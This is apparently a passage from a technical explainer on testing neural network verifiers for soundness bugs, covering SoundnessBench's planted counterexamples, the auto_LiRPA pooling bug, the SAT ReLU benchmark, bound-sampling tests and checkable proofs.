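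Finally, they attacked every box again with much stronger settings (1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each) and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. If an attack succeeded in a box, they dropped the counterexample planted there. This left 206 of the original 260, in 26 networks of nine designs. The benchmark also has 260 boxes without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume that every answer is sat.

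Measurements on two of the networks help explain why the attacks fail. In one, with 25 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube that extends 0.00026 in each direction fills about one part in $10^{82}$ of the box. But 0.00026 is about two thousand times the spacing of 32-bit floats just above 1, so converting the input to 32 bits would not normally destroy the counterexample.

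### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on the benchmark, allowing 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on activations and once splitting the input region. The next table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is for input splitting.

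| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, $\epsilon=0.2$, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, $\epsilon=0.5$, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, $\epsilon=0.2$, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, $\epsilon=0.2$, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, $\epsilon=0.2$, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

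The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause, a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of an image with its average, and the library computed bounds as if the patch always moved by its own width. In these networks it didn't, so the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Comparing the two tools' results might never have revealed the bug, because both gave the same wrong answer. SuperSimple also uses this library, so agreement among all three would be weaker evidence than it looks.

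The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspected a problem in how it works with Gurobi's quadratic program solver. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false proofs, but neither tool supports vision transformers, where 19 of the 29 errors occurred.

A verifier can also pass this test by proving very little. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of the ordinary queries about the vision transformers or the tanh networks, so their lack of false proofs there is no evidence that they handle those networks correctly. The same is true of PyRAT on average pooling.

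Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In the first version, the verifiers shrank the input box and all the intermediate bounds by a chosen fraction. No false proof appeared until that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Yet shrinking the box by more than 2% already excludes the planted point, because it lies so close to the corner. Presumably the verifiers couldn't prove the smaller box safe either. In the second version, the verifiers skipped some of their subproblems at random, and no false proof appeared until they skipped at least 38%. Zhou and colleagues take these results as a sign that the benchmark works, but the results also mean that it can miss serious bugs.

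### SoundnessBench in the competition

The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries about two larger networks, one with residual connections. According to Ladner and colleagues, only some of the queries contain a planted counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, also competed and could have known the answers.

Eight of the thirteen tools entered SoundnessBench. Together they received 24 penalties in the whole regular track, not counting NeuralSAT's 86 on safeNLP, so they received between 0 and 24 on SoundnessBench.

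These totals are weak evidence about soundness, however, because the scoring did not use the planted counterexamples. A tool was penalised for a false proof only if a competing tool found a counterexample, which the training was meant to prevent. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers in future competitions. That would take one extra replay per planted input.

### Networks that encode a logic puzzle

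SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, has known answers of both kinds. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 random Boolean formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses with three terms, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. These formulas have at most 100 variables, and an ordinary logic solver can usually solve formulas of that size easily.

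Manino turns each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. A violation is any input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$, where $y_1$ tests the clauses and $y_2$ tests whether the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. With $c$ clauses and $v$ variables, the network has $c + 2v$ hidden units. The following construction fits that description.

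For each clause $j$, let $L_j$ be the sum of its terms, with "not $x_i$" counted as $1 - x_i$. Then

$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_{j} \max(1 - L_j,\, 0), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big[\max(x_i, 0) - 2\max(x_i - \tfrac12,\, 0)\big].$$

Each bracket in $y_2$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. For the clause above, the input (0, 0, 1) gives $L = 0$ and $y_1 = 0$, because the clause is false. The input (1, 0, 1) gives $L = 1$, $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$, which is a violation. The input (0.5, 0.5, 1) also gives $y_1 = 1$, but $y_2$ is 1, so it isn't a violation.

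In this construction, rounding cannot make a correct answer doubtful. If the formula is satisfiable, the satisfying input consists of zeros and ones, and every intermediate value is a small multiple of one half, which floating-point arithmetic computes exactly. The margin is exactly zero, but this is still a violation because the inequalities are non-strict.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input misses by at least 0.5. Rounding an input to the nearest zeros and ones moves it a total distance $D = y_2$. Some clause is false at the rounded input, so its $L_j$ at the original input is at most $D$, and so $y_1$ is at most $D$ too. The margin is therefore at most the smaller of $D - 1$ and $-D$, which is never above −0.5.

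A solver can find an exact counterexample but report an input as 0.999999 instead of 1, so that the reported point narrowly fails to be a counterexample. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 before submitting them avoids this.

All thirteen tools entered SAT ReLU in 2026. The benchmark can expose both wrong sat answers and wrong unsat answers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) also deals with properties known to hold. SAT ReLU's networks have a single hidden layer and only ReLUs, so a verifier can answer all 100 queries correctly and still mishandle average pooling or tanh.

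Known answers can also test software verifiers, which analyse the code that runs a network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how these verifiers did on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems with known answers, when given 15 minutes for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. The study judged the tools only against the known answers, because the programs that validate software witnesses are themselves verifiers and might be wrong. It warns that some of the correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses.

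### Testing the bounds inside a verifier

A planted counterexample exposes a bug only if the bug leads to a wrong final answer. ACT's comparison of sampled runs with its calculated bounds, which Ladner and colleagues credit to a paper by Liu and Sui, tests the verifier's intermediate results directly. For a hidden value $z_k$ with claimed bounds $l_k$ and $u_k$, every input $x$ in the region must satisfy

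$$l_k \le z_k(x) \le u_k .$$

One value outside its bounds shows that the bounds are wrong, and the first layer where this happens is a good place to look for the bug.

In the toy network $y = -|x_1 + x_2|$, both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so their sum lies between −4 and 4. Suppose a faulty verifier bounds the sum between −2 and 2. It then concludes that $y \ge -2$ and "proves" $y > -3$, although the output at (2, 2) is −4. A quarter of random inputs have a sum outside the claimed bounds, while only a sixteenth violate the property. The property $y > -5$ is true, so no counterexample exists and the faulty verifier answers correctly, but the same quarter of inputs still reveals the bug.

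Random sampling works less well on larger networks. A unit that adds 100 inputs between −1 and 1 can reach any value from −100 to 100, but at random inputs it almost never leaves the range from −25 to 25, so sampling would miss a faulty bound of ±50. In the first layer, the tester can find the true maximum by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the sum. In later layers, a gradient attack on the unit can help, though it may also fail.

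Unlike testing with a planted counterexample, this test needs access to the verifier's internal bounds. It also can't detect when a verifier computes every bound correctly but skips one of its subproblems. The sampled runs use floating point, so a value $10^{-8}$ outside its bounds may be due to rounding, and the tester needs an error tolerance here too.

A verifier bug is easier to fix when the example that triggers it is small. *DelBugV* (2023) describes a tool that starts from a query on which two verifiers disagree and looks for a smaller network that still triggers the error. The tool runs the network on the input returned by the verifier that answered sat. If the input satisfies the query, the other verifier is faulty. If not, the tool treats the verifier that answered sat as faulty and the other as correct. This second conclusion is less reliable, because an input that fails the check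 does not show that the property holds.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

None of these tests can show that a verifier has no bugs, or that a particular unsat answer is right. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses part of this problem with ProveSound, which tries to prove that the rules a verifier uses to compute bounds are correct for every network up to a certain size. If the proof fails, ProveSound returns values that describe a network on which the rule is incorrect. But proving a rule correct does not show that separate code implements it correctly.

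A checkable proof would support the individual answer even if the verifier has bugs. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that each one ends in a contradiction. For the toy network and the violation $y \le -5$, one case requires the hidden value $a$ to be at least 5, while the bounds limit it to 4, and a gap of 1 is too large for rounding to close. If the violation were $y \le -4.0000000001$, the gap would be only $10^{-10}$, and a checker that used 32-bit floats would round the threshold to −4 and eliminate the gap. Exact rational arithmetic avoids this problem, and it is more practical in a checker than in a solver because the checker does not have to search. A checker that uses ordinary floating point may accept a contradiction that is only a rounding error, so users need to know which arithmetic a checker uses before they rely on it.

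Proof-producing verifiers are not yet a general solution. Zhou and colleagues note that each method of producing proofs is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot test the others. Elboher, Isac and colleagues report in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that existing proof-producing verifiers did not support abstraction. Abstraction replaces a network with a simpler one, and many tools rely on it for large networks. Their framework proves the property for the simpler network and separately justifies the replacement.
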